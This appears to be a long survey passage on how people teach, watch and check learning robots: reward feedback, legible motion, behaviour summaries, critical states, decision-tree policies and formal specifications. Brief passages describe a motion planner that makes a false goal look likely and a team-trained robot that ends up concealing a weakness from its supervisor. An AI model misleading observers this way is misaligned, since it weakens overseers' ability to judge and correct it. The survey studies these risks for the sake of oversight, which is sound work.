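A learner can treat praise as an incentive to collect or as a message to interpret. In simple tasks, both kinds of learner need the same feedback. Someone teaching a dog to press a lever, for example, would reward the press either way. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which the two kinds of learner need different feedback. The article builds on the group's 2015 experiments and adds virtual learners that respond to what people teach them.

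The learner is a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. It starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up, up, right and right to reach the house, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right. A teacher who uses praise as a message marks each step as right or wrong. If the dog walks up, up and right, cuts down through two garden tiles, and then steps left to where it started, four of its six steps are right, including the one that leaves the garden. With +0.5 for praise and −0.5 for a scolding, the dog gets +1 per lap, so the lap is a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of praise as an incentive would have to prevent this, for instance by rewarding the dog only when it entered the house. The test is therefore whether people's feedback contains such cycles.

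In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 steps, one for each way of leaving each tile, and each taken by a different dog. Their ratings for the six steps of the lap added up to +1.20 on average. That sum could be misleading if a scolding hurts more than praise pleases, so Ho and colleagues also asked participants which combinations of feedback a dog would choose over no feedback. They counted a loop that included punishment as a cycle only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would want it. Even so, 36 of the 39 had created at least one cycle.

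Teaching styles differed. Fifteen people mostly praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, as if to say "this is a good place to be". Such praise also produces cycles, because the dog can keep getting it by walking back and forth along the path.

People might still remove the cycles once they saw a dog exploiting them. In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, the learners changed their behaviour in response to feedback. Some maximised reward. Others treated each response as evidence about π*, the policy that the teacher had in mind:

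P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) Π_i P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*)

Here h is the history of steps and responses, and P(π*) is the probability the learner gave the policy beforehand. Each factor in the product is the probability that a teacher with that policy in mind would give response f_i to action a_i in state s_i. In the simplest version, the learner starts with 2,592 equally likely policies, one for every combination of directions on the eight tiles outside the house.

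Policy Shaping uses the same kind of inference. Each "good dog" makes the dog more certain that the step was right, but gives it no reason to repeat the step for more praise.

People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that interpreted feedback went into the house consistently. Dogs that maximised reward often paced the path collecting praise. A simulated teacher that used rewards as incentives succeeded with every type of learner, so the task was feasible. Participants who taught a reward-maximising dog watched it pace, but they didn't cut their praise for the intermediate steps any more than other participants did. In one experiment, people gave slightly more praise to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The overall pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy.

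This way of teaching makes sense among people. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but does no harm to be as effective as a harmful one. A reward-maximising robot doesn't infer a message from punishment, but Ho and colleagues' participants kept teaching as if it did.

They could nevertheless judge how well a dog was doing. In another experiment, 37 people each spent eight game days training a dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. After each day they rated its ability, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true probability of a correct step. Their ratings of its improvement since the day before had a correlation of only 0.44. The high correlation for ability is partly due to the design, since each person rated only a few days and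 the dog mostly got better. It is more telling that all 37 rated their own training above the midpoint of the scale, although their feedback had no effect.

### Seeing progress and guessing at the cause

Live teaching is a poor way to measure what people understand, because a trainer's feedback changes the robot she is judging. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine they were teachers but only let them watch.

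Hilpert and colleagues started with nine interviews, five of them with students who had some exposure to reinforcement learning. Participants thought aloud while watching a Q-learning program learn to cross a frozen lake. Their inferences were mostly about how the program made decisions (50 mentions), what it knew (36), what its goals were (23) and how it learned (18). The researchers acknowledge that asking what was going on in the program's "brain" may have encouraged people to describe it in human terms.

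One inference was that the program wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Its reward did not include safety. In the standard version of this game, reaching the exit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and falling into a hole ends the attempt. A program rewarded only for reaching the exit therefore learns to stay out of holes, which makes its route look cautious. Someone who mistakes this for a general concern for safety will expect caution around other hazards too. But a cleaning robot trained this way would learn to avoid a stairwell because falling ends its run, and would not learn to avoid a toy that it could crush and drive on.

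The larger study recruited 34 people online and used two household tasks. In one, a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid had to reach two patches of dirt and the exit without breaking vases. It learned with the same tabular Q-learning, which stores a number for each pair of state and action. In the other, a simulated arm had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. It learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that uses neural networks and suits continuous movements. The researchers cut a recording of each robot's training into early, middle and late clips. After each of the six clips, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered an open question on each of the four themes from the interviews. That gave 34 × 6 × 4 = 816 answers, which contained 1,105 statements.

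People's estimates of progress rose from clip to clip and had the same general shape as the robots' real learning curves. People also correctly judged that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm was ahead later. Matching the learning curves was a fairly easy test, because both robots ended up mastering their tasks and everyone saw the clips in order, so a person who assumed steady improvement would also have done well. It is harder to guess that the lead would change, so those judgements are better evidence that people were responding to what they saw.

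Their explanations were less accurate. One person thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, and another thought a robot was calculating the right path to the dirt. On each tile, a robot trained with Q-learning looks up the stored numbers and takes the action with the highest one, without mapping the room or planning a route. Only eight statements mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning mechanisms, although the participants had read a simple introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of each robot's rewards.

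Some participants also thought the arm was trying to deliver the medication safely to the patient. Its reward depended only on the distances between the hand, the box and the target, with a bonus when the box arrived. The patient existed only in the story participants read, so they probably took this goal from the story and not from the arm's movements.

The questions may also have encouraged such answers. Asking "What goals do you think the robot has?" implies that it has some. Some people still said that a robot had no goal or wasn't learning. But by the last clips, when the robot's behaviour had become orderly, people had almost stopped saying that it lacked knowledge.

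People can see that a robot is getting better without knowing what it has learned. In the last clip, a robot that has mapped the room looks the same as one that has memorised a good move for each tile. They would behave differently if someone put a vase on the usual route. A robot with an up-to-date map could plan a way round it, while the other would have to hit vases repeatedly before it learned a new route.

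The study didn't ask people to predict a robot's next move or to pick out a faulty robot, so it provides little evidence about whether they would notice that something had gone wrong. Nobody in the study taught a robot, so it also didn't show whether people's mistaken explanations would have led to worse teaching. The categories themselves are somewhat uncertain, since one researcher did the main coding and the study reports no measure of agreement between coders.

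### What observers say they would teach

After each clip, the same 34 people also said how they would help the robot learn better. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) used these 204 answers to develop a framework called TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). A trigger is the behaviour that makes a teacher want to step in, and an objective is what she wants to change. A signal is what she does about it, and a strategy is her overall approach, such as coaching the robot as it works.

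Different comparisons can trigger a person's feedback. One person remarked that the robot's aim had improved a lot, which compares the robot with its earlier performance. Another complained that it failed even to touch the box, which compares it with what the task requires. A robot that still misses the box but comes closer than before would earn praise by the first standard and criticism by the second. An algorithm that receives only +1 or −1 gets no information about which standard the teacher used.

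Many of the objectives concerned the robot's knowledge. People wanted to tell it where the vases were, give it a map or make its goal clearer. This follows from the mental models in the first study, because a person who thinks a robot reasons about a room will want to tell it about the room. The table shows what the algorithms in earlier sections can do with each of the five kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example from the answers | What the algorithms do with it |
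|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Give positive feedback when the robot turns towards the dirt | TAMER and COACH learn from it directly |
| Corrective advice | Slow the arm down | Takeover methods can learn it if the teacher performs the correction herself |
| Demonstration | Get behind the medication and push it | Imitation learning copies the movement |
| Sharing information | Provide a map of the dirt and furniture | TAMER, COACH and the takeover methods have no input for it |
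| Withholding | Leave everything alone once the robot is learning the best path | TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence; SPARC counts it as approval |

Withholding is the easiest of these to misread, because a teacher may also stay silent to see whether the robot can manage alone. SPARC's algorithm would then count the robot's mistakes as approved.

Hilpert and colleagues argue that watching without intervening reveals people's natural approach, because live teachers adapt their feedback to compensate for an algorithm's quirks. Sophie's Kitchen offers some support, since object clicks would have looked much rarer to someone who studied only the end of the sessions. But people who only watch may not teach as they say they would. In the *Q-OIL* study, people's live corrections were less efficient than their own demonstrations, and someone who writes "slow the arm down" hasn't had to do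 it with a joystick. Hilpert and colleagues suggest using TOSS to build more realistic simulated teachers for testing algorithms. These would also need data from live sessions on how often people use each signal and how well they carry it out.

### Sharing the robot's view

A trainer can also misjudge a robot because she sees more than it does. Crick, Osentoski and colleagues found in *Human and Robot Perception in Large-scale Learning from Demonstration* (2011) that people who saw only what a robot could sense were worse at steering it through a maze, but better at teaching it, than people who saw more.

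For example, suppose the robot's sensors give the same reading at two corners, but the way out is to the left at one and to the right at the other. A person with a full view turns the right way at both. The demonstrations then pair the same reading with opposite actions, and a policy that copies them may turn left half the time at either corner. Someone who sees only the sensor reading can't tell the corners apart either, so she has to find a rule that works at both, such as always keeping the wall on her left. Her route will be longer, but the robot can learn it because it depends only on information the robot has.

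The same restriction would be risky for a person supervising the robot for safety. If the sensors can't detect a glass door, she won't see it either and can't warn the robot. Nexi's alarm avoided this problem because it alerted the trainer to what the robot was missing without restricting her own view of the room.

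## Making a robot's behaviour more informative

The alarm on Nexi gave Knox information that the robot's movements didn't. Engineers can also change the movements so that they reveal more, or pick out the few moments of behaviour most worth watching. Both approaches give the observer better evidence, but they don't make the policy itself easier to read. She still judges it from outside, although many of these methods need numbers from inside the policy, such as its action values, to select what to show her.

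### Movements that reveal a goal

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. The shortest path to the right-hand cup is a straight line that starts out close to the line to the left-hand cup, so a person who wants to pick up whichever cup the robot leaves can't tell at first which one that will be.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of movement. A movement is predictable if someone who knows the goal would expect that path. It is legible if someone who sees only the beginning can quickly and correctly infer the goal. A straight line to the goal is predictable but not very legible.

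Dragan and colleagues model an observer who assumes that the robot moves efficiently. When the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for goal G is:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is the probability she gave goal G beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The fraction compares the route through Q with the best route from the start, so a path that is a detour on the way to G makes G less likely.

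In the example, let every 10 cm of movement carry a penalty of 1. The hand starts equally far from both cups, so only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight line, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup and 25 cm from the other, which gives the right-hand cup a probability of 61%. If the hand instead swings out until it is directly in front of the right-hand cup, the probability there is 70%, and the whole path is 3% longer than the straight line. Swinging out another 5 cm raises the probability to 76% but makes the path 11% longer than the straight line.

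The formula favours ever wider swings, even when they stop helping people infer the robot's goal. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how surprising a movement could become. Their studies with novices found that legibility rose significantly within this limit. Beyond it, people found the movement confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

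In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and raised people's ratings of trust and comfort. She also extended the mathematics to deception. A planner that can make its true goal look likely can use the same model of the observer to make a false goal look likely, and the observer can't tell from the movement alone which it has done.

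### Legibility in a learned policy

Dragan's planner needs a goal, a list of alternatives and a cost for each path. A learned policy may not have a goal position at all. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, instead have the observer guess which of several trained policies the robot is following. They adjust the action values of the robot's policy π:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

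P(π | s, a) is the probability that a simulated observer assigns to the robot's actual policy π after seeing action a in state s, if she considered all the candidate policies equally likely beforehand. The weight α sets how much legibility counts.

Suppose driving straight on is worth 5.0 but is equally likely under two candidate policies, so P is 0.5. Turning right is worth 4.8 and gives the true policy a probability of 0.9. At α = 1, the adjusted values are 4.31 and 4.69, so the robot turns right. At α = 0.1, they are 4.93 and 4.79, and it drives straight on.

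Persiani and Hellström tested the method in simulated tunnels with obstacles and patches of four colours, where the robot's policy earned reward for only one colour. With the adjustment, the robot avoided the other three, because crossing them would have suggested a different policy.

| Weight α | Share of possible reward collected | Observer's average probability for the true policy | Tunnels completed without a collision |
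|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 36% | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 48% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 51% | 87% |

Persiani and Hellström conclude that the losses are noticeable only at high weights. This fairly describes the reward, but collisions rose from 1% to 5% of tunnels even at the lowest weight they tried.

The observer in this experiment was a program that used the same action values as the robot, and no people took part. The method also needs action values for every candidate policy, including those the robot isn't using, and it can only help an observer choose among those candidates. If the candidates are "reach for the red cup" and "reach for the blue cup", making the robot's behaviour more legible won't reveal that it has learned to reach to the left.

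### Choosing which moments to show

Most of what a robot does is routine, so watching it for an hour may teach an observer little. A behaviour summary is a short selection of recorded situations that shows how a policy acts. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select situations by their importance, which is the gap between the best and worst action values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

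Suppose a delivery robot can pass a chair on the left, worth 10, or on the right, worth 9. The importance of this state is the difference, 1. At the top of a staircase, turning round is worth 10 and driving on is worth −50, so the importance is 60, and the summary shows the staircase. *I Don’t Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour.

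Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Pac-Man programs that had trained for different lengths of time. People judged the programs' abilities more accurately from its summaries than from baseline summaries, and most accurately from the summaries of a version that favoured varied situations.

The selection depends on the policy's own estimates, which may be wrong. A robot that has never fallen down a staircase may estimate the value of driving on as 9 instead of −50. The staircase then has an importance of 1, the same as the chair, and the summary leaves out the situation that the observer most needs to see.

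Importance also ignores how many of the actions are bad. Suppose a robot has five actions. In one state, four are worth 10 and one is worth −50, while in another, one is worth 10 and four are worth −50. Both have an importance of 60, although a robot choosing at random would usually be safe in one and usually come to harm in the other. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the gap between the best value and the average. It is 12 in the safer state and 48 in the more dangerous one. They call a state critical if

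max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the engineer chooses.

For a policy without action values, the software can measure the entropy of its action probabilities, which is low when a few actions have most of the probability. This works only if training has kept the policy random wherever the choice of action makes little difference. Otherwise, the policy may give one action almost all the probability in every state, and every state would count as critical. Both measures need only the network's outputs, so nobody has to interpret its weights.

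### Critical states and trust

Huang and colleagues want a supervisor to compare the policy's critical states with those she considers critical. Suppose a self-driving car treats stopping as critical when a pedestrian is on a crossing, but not when a pedestrian is anywhere else. The supervisor can then refuse to use the car, or be ready to take over when someone steps into the road away from a crossing.

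Huang and colleagues tested how 72 people responded to errors in such lists, using made-up critical states for the video game Pong. A wrong action in a critical state sharply lowered people's trust. Neither leaving out a critical state nor including an unnecessary one significantly lowered it. The pedestrian example depends on people noticing an omission, which they seem to be bad at even in a very simple game.

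In the main study, 60 people judged two trained policies for steering a simulated car. The better one crashed every 700 steps on average. The other crashed every 640 steps and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another a minute of driving, and a third states chosen at random. Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

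Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The evidence that critical states help people trust the right policy therefore comes from what participants said they would do, since none of them had to take over a moving car.

The same group was also less inclined than the others to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this extra trust as a benefit, but the benefit is less clear for the worse policy, which still failed in simple traffic.

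### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

A clip may be worth showing for reasons other than importance. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) tried several of these on programs that played Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river with floating logs.

| What the clips show | How the software finds them | What it needs |
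|---|---|---|
| Common or rare situations | Counts visits to each state | A log of states |
| Certain or uncertain choices | Measures how evenly the program spread its choices over the actions | A log of states and actions |
| Best or worst moments | Compares a state's value with the values of the states that can follow it | State values and a log of transitions |
| Recoveries | Finds a likely route from a worst moment to a best one | State values and a log of actions and transitions |

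Counting is easy in this game because the program's state has only four features, one for what lies in each direction. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a robot's software would have to group similar images before counting them.

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three programs to play a game. One played well, and one could see cars from so far away that it hesitated on the road. The third had such a large penalty for landing in the water that it never tried to cross the river. The analysis covered 77 people, who watched clips and said where each program spent its time and where it needed practice. The researchers scored how far these answers differed from the programs' records, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

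Clips of the dithering frog's best moments gave a poor idea of where it spent its time, scoring 0.70 on a measure where lower is better, while clips of its uncertain choices scored 0.04. For the program that played well, clips of uncertain choices scored 0.37 and clips of common situations scored 0.03. An engineer therefore needs to know something about the policy's faults before picking the best kind of clip. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend showing a variety of clips, since showing only good or only bad moments misled people.

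No kind of clip scored better than 0.44 on where the third frog needed practice, but this may be partly due to the scoring method. It measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each part of the game, and this frog never died in the river because it never went in. Anyone who sensibly answered that it needed practice there was therefore marked wrong.

### Searching for a specified behaviour

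A summary can only show what the robot did while the software was recording. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, search for situations that bring out a behaviour the user specifies, such as very jerky movement. Their method samples situations using Bayes' rule:

P(situation | behaviour) ∝ P(situation) · P(behaviour | situation)

Suppose a cup stands in the middle of the table 90% of the time and against a wall 10% of the time. The arm moves jerkily in 1% of attempts with the cup in the middle and in 90% with the cup against the wall. Multiplying the two probabilities for each position gives 0.009 for the middle and 0.09 for the wall, so about 91% of the sampled situations have the cup against the wall. An engineer who sees ten of them will suspect that the wall causes the jerky movement. The factor P(situation) also makes the search unlikely to return scenes that would hardly ever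 occur, such as a cup balanced on the arm.

A real scene has too many possible arrangements to list, so the software makes small random changes to a situation, runs the robot's controller in each new version, and tends to keep changes that increase the product.

RoCUS runs the controller and measures its behaviour without using anything from inside the policy, so Zhou and colleagues could apply it to deep networks and two older kinds of controller, in navigation and in reaching with a seven-jointed arm. In practice it needs a simulator, because trying thousands of awkward situations on a real arm would be slow and might break the arm. Someone also has to think of the behaviour to look for, so an engineer who asks only about jerky movements won't learn that the arm moves smoothly towards the wrong object.

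*Bayes-TrEx* (2020) uses similar sampling to examine classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as images into categories. It looks for inputs that produce a chosen level of confidence, for example images that a network rates as equally likely to show a cup or a bowl. This requires the network's confidence as well as its final answer.

### Signals during teaching

A trainer could use such information while the policy is still changing. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Some methods use questions to the teacher to narrow this gap. Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a chair leg but not where to put it. The software can show the teacher two recordings in which the arm grasps the leg the same way but carries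 it to different places. Her choice teaches the robot where the leg goes, and the pair of recordings shows her what the robot has and hasn't learned. To choose such a pair, the software has to compute which reward functions are still plausible given her earlier answers.

More information doesn't always lead to better teaching. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement While Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) gave people training a program with TAMER an extra display, which showed either how uncertain the program was about its actions or how well it was performing. Both displays could make people train for longer and give more feedback. The uncertainty display produced the most feedback but led the program to perform worse, whereas the performance display led it to perform substantially better.

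Li and colleagues used a simulation to look for an explanation, and it suggested that trainers may give poor feedback just to lower the displayed uncertainty. A program can become more certain about an action whether the trainer's judgement of it is right or wrong, so a trainer who treats the display as a score can improve that score without improving the policy. The performance display gave trainers a target closer to the intended one. It also requires only a record of results, while uncertainty has to come from the learned model.

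Li and colleagues' results suggest that designs like the undecided glances that Thomaz and colleagues planned for Sophie would probably lead trainers to give more feedback, but the robot might not learn more as a result.

### When the better teammate reveals less

Movements that reveal something take extra time, as the swing towards the cup did. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) worked out when that time is well spent. In their model, a person and a robot share a reward, but the person doesn't know the robot's type, for example whether it is "capable" or "confused". Sagheb and colleagues call a robot opaque if its movements leave the person with the same belief about its type whichever type it is. This is different from an opaque policy, which is one whose decision process nobody can read.

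In the simplest example, a person and a robot jointly move a hand along a line from 0 to 2. They earn 1 if the hand is at the block at 0 after five steps, and 2 if it is at the block at 2. At each step, the person can add a movement of 0.2 in either direction or nothing. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, while a confused one can only add 0.1 to the left. The hand starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

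A capable robot could reveal its type by moving right. Suppose the person also moves right, bringing the hand to 0.9, but the robot's move raises her confidence that it is capable to only 40%. If she turns back now, they will reach the near block, worth 1, whatever the robot's type. If she continues and the robot turns out to be confused, the hand will be at 1.0 with three steps left, too far from either block. Continuing is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, which is less than 1, so she turns back and the robot's signal gains the team nothing. If a single step had made her certain that the robot was capable, she would have continued and they would have reached the far block.

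Sagheb and colleagues solved the full game and found that, from this starting point, both types of robot do best by always moving left. In further simulations, hiding the robot's type was best from fewer starting points when the person learned quickly or the task lasted longer. In very short tasks, hiding it could be best even when the person learned as fast as possible.

Sagheb and colleagues then ran two studies with people to compare the policy that was best for the task, which hid the robot's type, with one that received a bonus for revealing it. Thirty participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time, and 13 others took turns with a real robot arm to build towers of six blocks. In both studies, people earned higher rewards with the robot that hid its type, but they showed no clear preference for either robot. In the tower task, people identified the type correctly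 48% of the time with the robot that hid it, no better than guessing, and 75% of the time with the robot that received the bonus.

The tower task's scoring favoured the first robot. The team gained 0.5 when both partners picked the same kind of block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while a taller block added only 0.1. A robot that picked the same block regardless of its own type was easy to match. The result shows that hiding can help in tasks like this one, but not how common such tasks are in factories.

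The reward covers only the tower that the team is building, so a robot can be a good teammate and still be hard to oversee. With the robot that hides its type, a person can predict the next block without knowing whether the arm could lift a larger one. This tower doesn't depend on that knowledge, but a supervisor needs it to decide whether the arm needs repair or can take on heavier work. Training a policy only to maximise the team's score doesn't reward it for revealing this information, so it can end up concealing a weakness even though nobody intended it to deceive anyone.

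The conflict is greatest when the robot can communicate only by moving. If a light on its arm showed whether it could lift large blocks, the supervisor would learn the robot's type without the team using up a move.

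## Policies whose decisions can be inspected

An inspectable policy lets people read an account of its decisions, such as a set of rules or a written plan, instead of inferring them from the robot's movements. The account is readable if people can understand it, and faithful if it describes what determines the robot's actions. If a robot arm always reached to the left, wherever the cup was, the message "reaching for the cup" would be readable but unfaithful. A printout of the arm's network weights would be faithful, but people couldn't understand it.

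### Decision trees, behaviour trees and programs

A decision tree asks a series of questions about the state, and the answers lead to an action. Here is a small one for a wheeled robot that should drive up to a ball and stop:

1. Is the ball in view? If not, turn left.
2. If it is, is it more than 10° to the right? If so, turn right.
3. If not, is it more than 10° to the left? If so, turn left.
4. If not, is it more than 50 cm away? If so, drive forward. If not, stop.

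If the ball is 2 m away and 15° to the right, the robot turns right, and a reader can see that the angle determined the turn. She can also check every situation at once. Only one answer leads to "drive forward", and the robot can't reach it unless the ball is in view. The tree has no question about obstacles, so the robot will drive into a vase between it and the ball. Someone who had only watched the robot in an empty room wouldn't know that. A tree for the left-reaching arm would have no question about the cup's position, and a reader could notice this without moving the cup.

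Engineers often write a robot's control by hand as a behaviour tree, in which the leaves are actions and tests, and the branching points set their order. A "sequence" runs its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" tries one option after another until one works. The ball robot might have a fallback with the options "approach the ball" and "search for the ball". A technician can see which step is active and what the robot will try next if that step fails. Ordinary programs are readable in a similar way, and they can also calculate and repeat steps. But a step such as "grasp the ball" may call a neural network, whose workings can't be read this way.

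Learning a good tree by trial and reward is difficult. In Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, one method that tried this scored only 104 out of 200 at balancing a pole on a moving cart, even after 200,000 attempts. Their own algorithm, VIPER, trains a network first and then copies its behaviour into a tree:

1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning. It will act as the teacher.
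2. Let the network control the robot, and record each state with the action it chose.
3. Draw a training set from the recorded states, picking each state s with a probability proportional to V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), where V and Q are the network's values.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Let the tree control the robot, look up what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, add these to the records and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

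Step 5 is DAgger with a network in place of the human expert. The weight in step 3 is the same gap in action values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, so VIPER would sample the delivery robot's staircase 60 times as often as the chair. The tree therefore uses its questions on states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward. For a perfect score at the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and actions) and DAgger's needed 7,967.

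| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart that moves to the right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong, with one paddle and a bouncing ball | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A person can follow one decision through even the largest of these trees, since about 13 questions lead to any action if the tree is balanced. Reading the whole tree at five seconds a node would take over 13 hours, and the reader would have to remember the earlier parts throughout. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that software can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree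 Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

Camera input is a harder obstacle. The network used to train the Atari Pong tree worked from images, but the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. A tree that worked from pixels would test whether, say, pixel 4,112 was brighter than 0.3, which anyone can understand but which reveals nothing about the ball. On a robot, a separate network usually has to turn the image into positions and distances, and its errors are passed on to the tree. When Nexi's cameras lost track of the object, a tree would have shown a sensible rule being applied to an out-of-date position.

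### Checking a tree by machine

Bastani and colleagues used decision trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. For a toy version of Pong, they wrote the tree's rules and the ball's motion as a set of inequalities and had a solver search for a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. In under five seconds, the solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. The same tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. The researchers found the branch responsible and added a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action. The solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

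Proofs about networks take much longer than proofs about trees. For Atari Pong, the researchers measured how far the seven inputs could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

The original toy Pong network didn't make the tree's mistake at the edge of the screen, so the two were different policies even though both had perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network made other mistakes. If the tree controls the robot, an engineer can read it to see accurately how the robot makes decisions. If the network stays in control and the tree is only used to explain it, the tree can have faults that the robot doesn't have and lack faults that it does.

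### Rudin's argument and the replies

Because of this problem, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should come from models people can read. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it in every case, because it would then be an equivalent model and people could use it instead. An explanation that matches 90% of the time misleads in the remaining cases, and the user doesn't know which those are. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

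*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a language model explaining a game-playing policy may rely on what it learned about the game during its own training and describe the policy inaccurately.

VIPER's results give limited support to one reply to Rudin, that readable policies perform worse. Its trees matched the networks on three tasks and scored 4% lower on the half-cheetah task. Bastani and colleagues also cite research suggesting that deep networks do well because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. That would explain why a tree can copy a policy that it would have struggled to learn directly.

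A more serious objection concerns perception. Nobody has a short list of rules for finding a cup in a camera image, and there is no obvious set of meaningful features for a robot that folds laundry. For images, Rudin proposes a network that classifies by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples. People can see the comparison, but a network still determines what counts as similar. For robots, her argument applies best to the choice of action once the objects and their positions are known, but many of the serious errors happen earlier, while the robot is identifying and locating the objects.

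### Formal specifications

A formal specification states what a robot's behaviour must satisfy without choosing each action. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such rules as limits on measured quantities over time. A rule for a robot that drives to its dock could be:

G_[0,60](distance to person > 1 m) ∧ F_[0,60](distance to dock < 0.1 m)

G means "always" and F means "at some time". For 60 seconds, the robot must stay more than a metre from the person, and at some point it must come within 10 cm of the dock. Planning software can search for a path that satisfies the formula. The formula allows the robot to touch the dock and then drive away, but someone who pictures a sensible drive to the dock will probably still approve it.

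*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people spot such gaps. The 62 participants saw the starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases after answering practice questions with feedback.

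On average they got 45% right. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. They tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly answering "valid" is the worse error for oversight, because it means approving a robot that can fail.

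The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the whole problem. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The task was new to all the participants, and real operators might improve with training. It was also harder than tracing one decision, because participants had to consider every plan a specification allowed. In data from an earlier study, students and researchers who knew a related logic judged single recorded sequences more accurately. They too mostly found mismatches harder to spot. But the specifications in *STL* had at most 49 symbols, which is short for a useful robot. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that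 claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

A specification accurately describes a robot's limits if the planner enforces it. Some software instead infers specifications from recordings of behaviour. These inferred specifications describe what the recordings have in common, which for the arm and the cup might be "the hand ends up on the left".

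### Written reasoning before action

A vision-language-action model already contains a language model, so engineers can train it to write text before it moves. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with the open model OpenVLA in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before each movement, their version restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step and gives a simple direction such as "move left". It then writes the gripper's position in the image and the coordinates of a box around each object. This text becomes part of the input the network uses to generate the action.

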